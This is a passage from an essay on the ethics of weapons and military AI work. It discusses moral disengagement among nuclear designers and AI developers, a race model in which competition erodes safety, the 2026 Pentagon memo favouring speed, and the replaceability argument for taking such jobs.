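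Rosenthal's interviewees described a similar isolation from other scientists. Some academics refused to send draft papers to people doing classified research. A young designer at Los Alamos complained that nobody outside reviewed the work, so people could do it very badly without anyone knowing. Classified projects could not go on a public CV, and other scientists gradually lost track of the people who worked on them. "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave," one man said. This isolation can keep people in the job even if their opinion of the bomb never changes.

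### A small star

Nuclear tests were the high point of a weapons designer's work until the United States stopped testing in 1992. Designers worked 60 to 80 hours a week, and an elite designer might spend 18 months preparing for an explosion that was over almost instantly. Gusterson compares a hydrogen bomb to a small star made on earth by its designer. Taking part in a test was a rite of passage, and younger scientists who arrived too late felt they had missed something important. Some of them went camping at the Nevada test site on weekends.

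Gusterson thinks the tests also reassured weapons designers. A designer predicted how the bomb would behave, saw the prediction come true, and concluded that people control the weapons. Gusterson places this "at a deep unconscious level", where nobody can check it, and admits that scientists also like doing experiments. If he is right, the tests reassured designers more than they should have, because a bomb exploding with the expected force doesn't show that a president will never use one by mistake or that deterrence will hold in the next crisis.

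Gusterson (2005) describes the 1970s and 1980s, when testing moved underground, as a period of routine. The work became more modest. Designers made weapons smaller and lighter by getting more power from less plutonium, and safer with features such as locks that prevent unauthorised use. Someone who spent a career on those locks could truthfully say that they had reduced the danger.

### Learning to speak about nuclear war

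In 1984, Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a summer workshop on nuclear strategy. The lecturers' calm puzzled her so much that she stayed for a year at the university centre that ran it. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes the strategists she studied, who advised governments on how to deter or fight a nuclear war but did not design bombs. She found many of them charming and decent.

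At first Cohn noticed the euphemisms. A "countervalue attack" means burning a city, and a "clean bomb" releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Then she learned to use the jargon herself and found it quick, racy and fun. Mastering it felt like mastering the weapons, and the more she used it, the less nuclear war frightened her.

She tried going back to plain English, but the strategists treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she used their terms, they gave her long and serious answers, but she could no longer say what worried her. Their closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", meaning a balance of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist. She found she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

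Blunter words would not have solved this, in Cohn's view, because the theory underneath is about weapons. She quotes an argument that if both superpowers had only single-warhead missiles, whoever attacked first would end up worse off. It takes roughly two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, so if each missile carries w warheads:

enemy missiles destroyed per missile fired = w / 2

If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up two missiles to destroy one. If each carries ten, as the American MX does, every missile fired could destroy five, so the attacker gains by shooting first. This calculation counts missiles but not deaths. Cohn objects that the attacker who is "worse off" in the first case has an untouched country, while perhaps a thousand nuclear bombs have hit the other side.

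A strategist could reply that this calculation is only meant to show which weapons would tempt a leader to attack in a crisis. That is useful to anyone who wants to prevent a nuclear war, and here it counts against missiles with many warheads. Cohn herself got excited about a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, then was appalled that she had wanted one when the moral argument was enough. Her stronger complaint is that strategic reasoning of this kind had become almost the only respectable way to discuss security.

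Most of the evidence that the language changes people is Cohn's own experience. Other newcomers told her that they too had stopped noticing it, but they concluded that the language was not the problem. Gusterson's experience partly supports hers, since his bad dreams about nuclear war stopped during his fieldwork. Neither designed weapons or had a career in weapons to defend, so familiarity alone may be enough to reduce fear. But it does not necessarily determine how people judge the work morally, since Cohn remained a critic while Gusterson came to regard the designers' work as "important and honorable".

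### Passing the problem along

These findings about secrecy, tests and jargon come from studies of nuclear weapons work in the 1980s and early 1990s. Nobody appears to have lived among military AI developers for years in the same way, so whether they also lose their fear is unknown. But researchers have interviewed AI developers about who is responsible for harm.

In secret work, compartmentalisation limits what each person knows. Even with a Q clearance, someone at Los Alamos or Sandia had to show a "need to know" to see top-secret data. Commercial programmers divide their work in a similar way, though not for secrecy. Since the 1970s they have built large systems out of modules, self-contained parts that hide their inner workings so that people can use them without studying how they were made. This makes big projects manageable, but it also makes it easy for people to think that other people's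 modules, and any harm those modules do, are not their concern.

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI developers from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The developers consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought dealing with it was someone else's job.

Developers' views on who was responsible for harm depended on how close they were to the people using their work. Those who made general tools felt furthest from the harm. One compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making machines and has a customer who turns the pipe into gun barrels. University researchers can distance themselves in a similar way by calling their work "basic". An engineer who built translation demos from existing parts thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.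 The technical lead of a company that built virtual-reality software for defence clients was closest to the users. He said he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" because programme managers dealt with the customers, and he wanted even less contact with customers than he had.

These developers are partly right. Someone who writes a free software library has little power to stop an army from using it. But if lack of power were the whole explanation, developers closer to the user would accept more responsibility, and the defence company's technical lead did not. He knew that his firm vetted its customers, and it had met most of them in person. He seems to have valued the distance for its own sake.

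Another interviewee, who did AI research for the military, worried that weapons might contain mathematical bias. He was less concerned about bias in his customers' decisions about whom to aim them at. An engineer can measure and correct software bias within a module, but can't do the same with the choice of enemy, which many people would say belongs to elected governments anyway.

Not asking about the rest of a project is harder to excuse under modularity than under compartmentalisation. A programmer who asks where the software goes may only annoy a manager, while a scientist who asks about another compartment may lose a clearance. One programmer Widder and Nafus interviewed did want to know where people used their software and for what purpose, but could not say for certain whether the US Army used it.

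AI agents could make the chain of responsibility even longer. *No One to Blame* (2026) points out that when agents start other agents, the chain can grow faster than anyone can trace it. A machine-learning engineer interviewed for the study said a developer might think, "I am just using someone else's component."

### Doubts that do not fade

Some people remain uneasy for years. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected 115 software engineers' accounts of ethical concerns about their work and interviewed 21 of the engineers. The most common concern was military use, raised by 17 people. Five of them mentioned software that lets drones navigate on their own, and most of the 17 feared their work would injure or kill people. The team advertised for engineers who had ethical concerns, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are or how often they fade.

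The study does show what keeps engineers from acting on their concerns. An engineer who reports a bug can expect thanks, as one interviewee received for finding one in a crane simulation, but an engineer at an arms company who objects to weapons is objecting to the reason the company exists. One firm let employees refuse to work on military software, but few people can count on such a policy. Respondents also mentioned debts, families and visas that depend on having a job, and a few said that a friendly boss made it harder to complain. One developer of combat simulations wanted to leave the industry, but his experience appealed mainly to other companies in it. Rosenthal's scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia described much the same trap.

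A larger survey suggests that regret and compliance often go together. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo analysed answers from 421 developers. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74 percent would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24 percent of the sample had regretted a project's social impact and would still build such a feature, because the two shares add up to more than 124 percent. However, the survey was about software in general, and a developer might regret one project and sincerely approve of another.

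In *Abstracted Away*, three graduate students, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), describe what happens to doubts like these in the routines of a university. They recorded 16 hours of discussion about their own experiences over six months and looked for common themes. In the first month of their graduate degrees, they read reports that armed forces were using computer vision (software that interprets images). They also read a paper that traced how research in the field had led to surveillance tools. All three were working to improve AI at the time and worried that this made them complicit. They do not report that anyone used their own work for military purposes.

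Their fellow students were curious about the subject but kept an emotional distance from it. Senior researchers kindly suggested building "ethical" versions of the technology, and some warned them against becoming known as just the "ethics person". Nobody forbade the question, but it had no obvious place in a career. The three also recall an earlier data science course whose workload made it surprisingly easy to put off a moral worry. Rotblat said his colleagues did the same before the first atomic test.

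Raman and colleagues call this emotional distancing "affect abstraction" and think researchers use it to tolerate the harm their work does. That may be true of some, but the only account comes from the three authors. A classmate who seemed detached might have thought about military computer vision and decided it was acceptable, or that it had little to do with their own research. The authors left out many details to protect people's privacy, so outsiders cannot judge which explanation is better. The authors say their own doubts lasted largely because they found one another.

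### Is this moral disengagement?

The psychologist Albert Bandura offered a general theory of how decent people do harm. Most people, he argued, avoid conduct they think is wrong because they would reproach themselves for it. Moral disengagement is his name for the ways they switch that self-reproach off while keeping their principles. He described eight of them, and each has a likely example in weapons work:

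| Mechanism | What the person does | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy cause | A bomb designer sees his work as part of the struggle against communism | Dreifus |
| Euphemistic labelling | Uses words that hide the harm | Strategists call dead civilians "collateral damage" | Cohn |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | A designer prefers nuclear weapons because conventional ones actually kill people | Dreifus |
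| Displacement of responsibility | Leaves the decision to an authority | Teller tells Szilard that inventing the bomb gives scientists no say in its use | Teller's 1945 letter |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Points to the many others involved | An AI developer, asked about drone killings, wonders "how much am I involved in that?" | Widder and Nafus |
| Disregard of consequences | Avoids learning about the harm | A technical lead leaves defence customers to programme managers | Widder and Nafus |
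| Dehumanisation | Stops seeing the victims as people | An analyst says the air force targets shoe factories, not people | Cohn |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the other side responsible | Reports of Japanese cruelty make some at Los Alamos readier to see the bomb used | Rotblat's interview |

None of these people used Bandura's terms, and some of the matches are doubtful. The analyst made his remark about shoe factories wryly, so he may have been mocking the euphemism. Teller may have believed, as many democrats do, that elected leaders should make such decisions. Nearly every mechanism Bandura describes can similarly be mistaken for innocent reasoning. Some causes are worthy, and someone who wrote a small part of a large system usually is less responsible than the person who fired the weapon.

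Moral disengagement requires that the person would otherwise condemn the work. A designer who sincerely believes that nuclear weapons prevent wars that would kill millions has no self-reproach to switch off. The designer could be badly wrong about deterrence, but that would be a factual mistake, which is not what Bandura's theory describes. Calling every such belief a "moral justification" would also make the theory impossible to refute, because any reason a designer gave for the work would count as evidence of disengagement.

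The theory better explains people who half admit that something is wrong. When acquaintances accused the AI developer in the table of helping to kill people with drones, he conceded that AI had been used for that: "You can't say it's not true because it is true." Cohn cites Steven Kull's interviews with nuclear strategists, some of whom recognised, at least some of the time, that their models did not match the real world. They kept using the models because "other people" believed in them, but could not say who those people were.

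A belief is more likely to be a reason for taking the job, rather than an excuse, if the person held it beforehand. The designer from North Korea seems to have hated communism long before he saw Livermore. The Vietnam protester is harder to judge, because he decided that nuclear weapons save lives just when he needed work and a laboratory was offering it. Both men told their stories years later, so they may misremember when their beliefs formed.

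It also matters whether designers' belief in the purpose of their work responds to events. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and testing stopped the following year, so people who had joined to fight communism might have thought about leaving. Gusterson instead heard a lot of talk among staff about being thrown away, and one man put a sign on his office door that read "Will work for food." Some of this anxiety eased once the government agreed to buy the laboratories expensive equipment for simulating tests. This reaction seems to show more attachment to the work than to its purpose, but Russia still had thousands of warheads, and a believer in deterrence had good reason to stay. Someone would have needed to ask the designers in 1985 what would make them stop to tell which motive kept them there.

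## How fear of a rival leads people to accept a known risk

Livermore's weapons designers saw Russia's remaining warheads as a reason to stay at the lab, because giving up a dangerous weapon that a rival keeps may be more dangerous than keeping it. Officials now defend military AI with a similar argument. It can persuade careful people to accept a risk they fully understand, and it depends on beliefs about the rival that they can seldom check.

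### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to arm. Suppose a country, wanting only to protect its bases, automates its air defences so that they react within seconds. Its neighbour, which cannot see that intention, sees that the country could now attack and survive the retaliation, so it automates its own forces. The first country takes this as proof that the neighbour was already hostile. Although neither wanted a war, both now depend on machines that react faster than their commanders can think.

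All countries may be better off without autonomous weapons, according to an essay in TIME, but a state that gave them up while another cheated could lose a war. States sometimes escape this problem. Armies held back from using poison gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, and the superpowers pulled back from neutron bombs without a formal treaty. Such restraint is easier when few countries can get the weapon, when most people find it horrifying and when it brings little military benefit. Many countries can get autonomous weapons, since a hobby drone that can follow a moving object costs a few hundred dollars. Nobody yet knows how much military benefit these weapons will bring.

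It is also hard to check what a rival's software can do. According to Breaking Defense (2017), Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said analysts could guess a new Russian tank's abilities by watching it parade across Red Square, but would discover the true nature of an enemy's AI only in battle.

### A race in which everyone acts sensibly

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of how competition affects safety in a race to build the first very powerful AI. They say the model also suits other technology races in which coming first brings a large advantage.

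Each team in the race has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe win. The possible outcomes are worth this much to a team:

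| Outcome | Value to the team |
|---|---|
| It wins, and its system works | 1 |
| A rival wins, and the rival's system works | 1 − e |
| The winner's system causes a disaster | 0 |

A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and suppose the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth 1 − e if the leader's system works and nothing if it fails:

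value of letting the leader win = s × (1 − e)

Or it can overtake, by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It then wins the race, but its system works only with that lower probability:

value of overtaking = just under s − d

The rival has no reason to overtake as long as the first value is at least as large as s − d:

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − d

s × e ≤ d

s ≤ d / e

So the leader can afford a safety level of d/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more. If it tried to be safer than that, the rival would overtake it. The leader would then drop some precautions to get back in front, and this would go on until the leader's safety had fallen to d/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. For a lead of 0.2 it produces these results:

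| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (0.2 / e, at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

If the leader in the middle row chose a safety of 0.5 instead of 0.4, overtaking would be worth almost 0.3 to the rival, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.25.

In the first row, the leader knows that its system will probably cause a disaster but goes ahead because it prefers a 20 percent chance of success to a rival's win, which would be worth nothing to it. Nobody in this race is reckless or misjudges the danger. The leader's skill and the technology are the same in all three rows, and only the level of enmity differs.

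### More knowledge can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the overall risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little. For μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
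| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. If they know everyone's capability, they can see when a race is close, and the leader in a close race can take few precautions without losing its lead. If they know only their own, the weak teams take the big risks but rarely win, so the winner has usually been more careful.

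When both μ and e are low, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only your own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if teams know each other's capability and 78 percent if they know only their own. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but there are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, with e at 0.5 and μ at 4, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

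These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure an army's enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention that the model also leaves out uncertain information, different levels of enmity between different teams, and races that unfold over time. In an online discussion, *AI arms race*, readers suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that some safety work also makes a system perform better, so precautions don't always slow a team down.

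Military AI differs from the model in other ways. The race has no finish line, because armies keep surpassing each other's best systems, and many failures kill a few people on one side instead of ruining everyone. Ruth's managers and their customer choose the safety level s, and an engineer like her decides only whether to work at that level.

The model also assumes that the leader knows the size of its lead. Suppose the true lead is 0.4 but the leader believes it is only 0.2. With e = 1, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.2 when it could have chosen 0.4 without falling behind, which raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent and gains nothing. The risk therefore depends a great deal on whether people who fear a rival are right about how close it is.

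### Work's question

In May 2016 Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors were to "go to Terminators" and these turned out to be "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". Scharre quotes the question in *Ground Robotics*, a slide presentation, and people still quote it when they discuss autonomous weapons.

According to the Daily Herald, Work said the United States would not give machines the authority to kill, with limited exceptions, but authoritarian governments might like weapons that let a handful of leaders act without relying on their troops. He said in AFP's *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) that America would have to decide how best to compete with a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines". Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said more bluntly that August that others were going to do it and the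 United States would be at a fundamental disadvantage if it didn't.

Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that armies may have to speed up to keep pace with rivals, even if they are uncomfortable doing so. Traders faced the same pressure when computers began buying and selling shares in milliseconds. This led to sudden crashes, and stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too violently, but nobody can halt a war in the same way.

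Whether a fast, bad decision is better than a slow, good one depends on the task. A ship's crew facing several incoming missiles may have no time to decide anything, which is why navies have had automatic defences since the 1980s. An officer choosing whether to bomb a building usually has more time, so deciding faster gains little, and a mistake may kill civilians. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought they had no time, but waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. Work's question is therefore a strong argument for automating some defences, but a weak one for automating every decision a rival might automate.

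### The memo of 9 January 2026

In a strategy memo, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth's orders include:

- seven fast-moving projects, each with a first demonstration within six months, among them AI agents to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution";
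- arrangements with suppliers that put the newest AI models into use within 30 days of their public release, as a main criterion for buying them;
- a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute;
- contracts that allow "any lawful use" of AI services, within 180 days.

He also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Nobody has built a perfectly aligned AI system, so an army that waited for one would wait forever, but that doesn't settle how much misalignment is too much. Hegseth does not define alignment or estimate either of the risks he compares. He orders monthly measurements of how quickly projects deploy AI, but sets no minimum level of alignment that a model must meet before it is used.

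Hegseth also says in the memo that the United States is already ahead. In the race model, a longer lead allows the leader to be safer. Hegseth wants to extend the American lead but doesn't propose using any of it to take precautions. He could argue that a lead in software disappears quickly, but he doesn't, and he doesn't name the rival or say how close it is.

Hegseth's memo is ambiguous about testing. It orders officials to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation, among other things. He could mean the obstacles that slow tests down, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts at least some testing rules among the obstacles. The new board cannot abolish testing, because federal law requires the armed forces to try out weapons under realistic combat conditions. But in May 2025 the Pentagon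 cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026).

### Shanahan's worry

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who later co-wrote the foreword to the 2026 survey of national security experts, warned about this in April 2025. As the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he had spent two years trying to get the armed forces to use more AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports his view that it is risky to say America will lose to China unless it fields AI as fast as possible. If the military rushed, soldiers would discover in battle that the systems did not work as intended, while the enemy was trying to make them fail.

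Shanahan thinks AI will need updates within hours or days during a war, and that someone in each unit may have to be qualified to test them on the spot. He was not asking for slow, traditional testing, but he worried that the fear of losing would leave no time for testing at all.

The same article gives an example of what testing can reveal. A Pentagon research agency developed a program for aerial dogfights that easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. When engineers put it in a real aircraft, the test pilots on board kept switching it off. Many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation made the pilots end the test.

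Scharre has said that he also worries about accidents with AI weapons, but he admits that this is a minority view in national security circles, where people tend to put staying ahead of competitors first, according to a profile in TIME. The 2026 survey suggests that the view has become less rare, at least among people who answer confidentially.

### When the rival had already stopped

Fear of a rival can justify a risk only if the rival is real. The physicists who feared a German bomb had good reasons but turned out to be wrong. Soviet biologists worked for much longer under a similar mistaken belief.

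On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, which use germs or toxins to cause disease. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to develop a second generation of these weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how this work began in about 1972 and used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. In the same year the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons.

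Ken Alibek was first deputy director of Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the Soviet biological weapons programme, before he defected in 1992. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998), his testimony to the US Congress, he said that more than 60,000 people worked on the programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Former Soviet weapons scientists have said their superiors told them that America secretly had a programme too, and they had no practical way to check. Their own work was so secret that even Biopreparat's managers did not know how their leaders made decisions. The Soviet government was also hiding a programme banned by a treaty it had signed, so it could easily imagine another government doing the same.

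The two programmes had also treated safety very differently. According to Alibek, the Americans had insisted on a vaccine or treatment for every germ they studied, to protect their researchers. Soviet planners thought the best weapons were diseases that nobody could prevent or cure. Where a treatment existed, as for plague, they wanted strains that would resist it. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and caused an outbreak. The Soviet programme was still taking these risks to compete with the American programme, which had ended ten years earlier.

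It is much less clear whether the leaders believed in the American programme. The Soviet documents are still secret, and the officers who ran the military side have said nothing except to deny that the Soviet programme existed or was offensive. Zilinskas draws mainly on civilian scientists, who lacked the clearance to know the Politburo's reasons. He also identifies a motive that had little to do with America. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and scientists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country "played the military card" to get it. They may have used a foreign threat partly to get funding for research.

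American supporters of military AI can draw the opposite lesson from the same history. After the United States stopped its biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own while bound by a treaty, so anyone in Washington who had predicted cheating would have been right. But the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and nobody ever used the Soviet biological weapons against it. Even when a rival will not stop, a country may have a better response than building the same weapon.

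### Is America losing the race to use AI?

The present competition is harder to judge, partly because Chinese military researchers complain about how far they trail other powers while American officials warn that China may overtake them. Both groups could be right about different technologies. Steckler reports that Chinese firms make over 80 percent of the world's commercial drones, while America and its allies dominate the market for advanced AI chips.

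Scharre told Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that the United States and China are not in an arms race in the strict sense of competition driving unusually high military spending. Bloomberg journalists estimated that AI accounted for about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre thinks the real contest is over who learns to use the technology. He estimated that the US military was at least five years behind the frontier of AI, and perhaps ten, so a lead of six to twelve months for American companies would mean little. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warns, as some Chinese experts do, that countries that believe they are racing will cut corners on testing.

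Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, studied how quickly American forces adopt autonomous drones. In 2023 the Pentagon launched its Replicator programme and promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, mostly Switchblades, missile-like drones that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed the bureaucracy. They had to use the services' existing contracts, and two separate offices managed different parts of the Switchblade. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat.

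Software for choosing targets has spread much faster. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told reporters that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude to the system raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. Scharre's estimate of a five-year lag looks too pessimistic for targeting software. But Steckler thinks the strikes have not brought strategic success.

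Steckler found that drones arrive late because of divided offices, missing components, untrained units and a shortage of factories. Testing also takes time, but dropping it would not supply the missing components. This resembles a high μ in the race model, where a team gains little by skimping on safety. Armies can update targeting software in days, however, so a developer who skips a test may gain time, and the temptation to skip tests is greater where the system is already fast.

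Slow adoption can also make people more impatient. Plumb, a former Pentagon AI chief, said in Defense One (2025) that competition with China called for an "all-hands-on-deck moment" and that she sometimes feared the moment was passing. Most of her complaints were about how the government buys and scales up technology, problems the Pentagon could fix without accepting more risk from the AI itself.

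### The AI Now critique

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of a race with China has lowered the safety standards Americans used to demand of dangerous technology. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They wrote nine months before Hegseth's memo.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, helped invent modern risk analysis at the height of the arms race with the Soviet Union, when he might have argued that there was no time for it. He thought engineers should calculate the risk and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. Engineers turn limits like this into requirements for particular systems.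 Under one common standard, the strictest class of safety equipment may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West say companies have filled the gap with their own tests, which measure a model's general abilities, not whether it is safe enough for a particular job. The two researchers contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions and would never certify "vehicles" in general. The companies also still use the terms of safety engineering, so a military official may think a model has passed a much stricter test than it has.

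They add that lowering standards for the sake of national security could damage it. An army that rushed to adopt commercial models out of fear of China might give China new ways to attack it, through the models' training data or the military systems connected to them.

Starr's example is weaker than it looks because he proposed his limits for power stations, and weapons scientists have sometimes judged the risks of their work in private, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did with the danger of igniting the atmosphere. Khlaaf and Myers West doubted in 2025 that military AI had any clear successes, but targeting software has spread since then and that doubt is now out of date. Their central prediction has held up better. Within a year, the head of the Pentagon had ordered officials to put speed ahead of alignment, and justified the order by calling the competition a race.

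### The reply from Ukraine

People who are already under attack have the best answer to this critique. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. It now takes as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the danger of equipment failing at the front, the soldier said they did not care at all: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Another soldier told him that their unit was still standing only because of its drone pilots.

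The effectiveness of AI guidance helps explain this attitude. A Ukrainian company called The Fourth Law sells an anti-jamming guidance module for about $300 per drone. According to a 2025 study that Steckler cites, AI navigation of this kind raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit without the module needs about five times as many drones to get the same number through. A developer who held back such a module for another year of testing would protect soldiers from its faults but leave them with drones that mostly miss, and some soldiers would die because of the delay.

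The race argument is strongest for Ukrainians because they know that Russian forces are already attacking them and adopting similar technology. Delay also harms people whom the developers may know by name, while the harm from a rushed guidance module is uncertain and probably smaller.

But "we simply stop using it" works only when soldiers notice the fault and can easily abandon the equipment. Both conditions usually hold for a small drone that a pilot steers for most of its flight, but neither holds for a decision-support system that has learned to select the wrong targets and produces convincing lists of them. Nor can anybody withdraw an automated strike that has already widened a war. Ukraine's own behaviour reflects this difference. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and its forces still do not trust fully autonomous weapons enough to use them on a large scale.

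The Ukrainian argument applies only partly to the American armed forces, since Hegseth asks them to act "as if" they were at war. The best reason to do so, which Steckler gives, is that factories and trained units take years to build and a war with China might not allow that time. The American military has made the mistake of moving too slowly and also of moving too quickly. During the Iraq war, hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of delays in supplying mine-resistant vehicles. In the Second World War, the Army rushed the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing it, and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to the enemy.

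Judging by the Switchblade, a military often doesn't have to choose between speed and testing. The Pentagon fielded it quickly by Pentagon standards, after limited tests that had not prepared it for the heavy jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly. More time on a test range with a good jammer would have made it a safer and better weapon. Steckler wants the Pentagon to build more such ranges and hire people to attack its own systems, which would let American engineers find faults quickly instead of discovering them in a war.

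## The arguments that leaving changes nothing and that staying allows influence

Governments often defend building a dangerous weapon by saying that a rival will build it if they don't. A researcher can likewise say that refusing harmful work changes nothing because someone else will do it, which is the replaceability argument. The influence argument is the bolder claim that a worried researcher does more good by staying and shaping the work than by leaving. Hans Bethe gave both as reasons for working on the hydrogen bomb. Either argument may be sound even if people can use it as an excuse.

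### George and the keener rival

In *A critique of utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) invented a chemist, George, to show what is wrong with judging actions only by their consequences. George has just finished a doctorate and is struggling to find work, partly because of poor health. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children (University of Notre Dame, *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*). An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects to these weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George and that the other candidate, who has no scruples, would pursue the research with far more zeal.

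According to Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, utilitarians would tell George to take the job because they think the right action is the one with the best results. His family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises Williams' two objections to this reasoning. The first is that it makes George responsible for what the other chemist does. The second is that it destroys his integrity by asking him to treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one more item in a calculation, when it is part of who he is.

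Williams accepted that other considerations can outweigh integrity. In another of his examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but offer to free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought that Jim probably should, and objected only to how easy utilitarians find the answer. Jim's situation differs from George's, though, because Jim knows exactly whom he would save and would be finished in a minute. George would work on the weapons every day for years, and could only guess that this would delay them a little.

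Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003) gives the consequentialist answer to Williams. Glover doubts that strong moral feelings are a reliable guide, since an atheist brought up to go to church may still feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday. He also thinks that people who refuse to take part in something bad, even when others suffer as a result, care too much about their own virtue. Glover argues that we can admire George for refusing and still think he chose wrongly.

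Whether taking the job or refusing it shows more integrity depends on what George is committed to. If he wants the world to have fewer chemical weapons, taking the job might serve that aim. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. But if George is committed to never making such weapons himself, taking the job would break that commitment whatever the result.

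The case for taking the job also depends on George doing it less well than his rival. Glover imagines a scientist who works just hard enough not to be fired. This scientist would have to deceive colleagues every day, and Glover doubts that anyone could keep the dishonesty or self-disgust from affecting the rest of their life. Most military researchers do their jobs as well as they can, so they cannot claim to be slowing the research.

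### Will someone else really do it?

The replaceability argument makes four claims about what happens if a researcher refuses a post:

1. Someone else will take it.
2. That person will start as soon.
3. They will do the work as well.
4. The refusal will have no other effects that matter.

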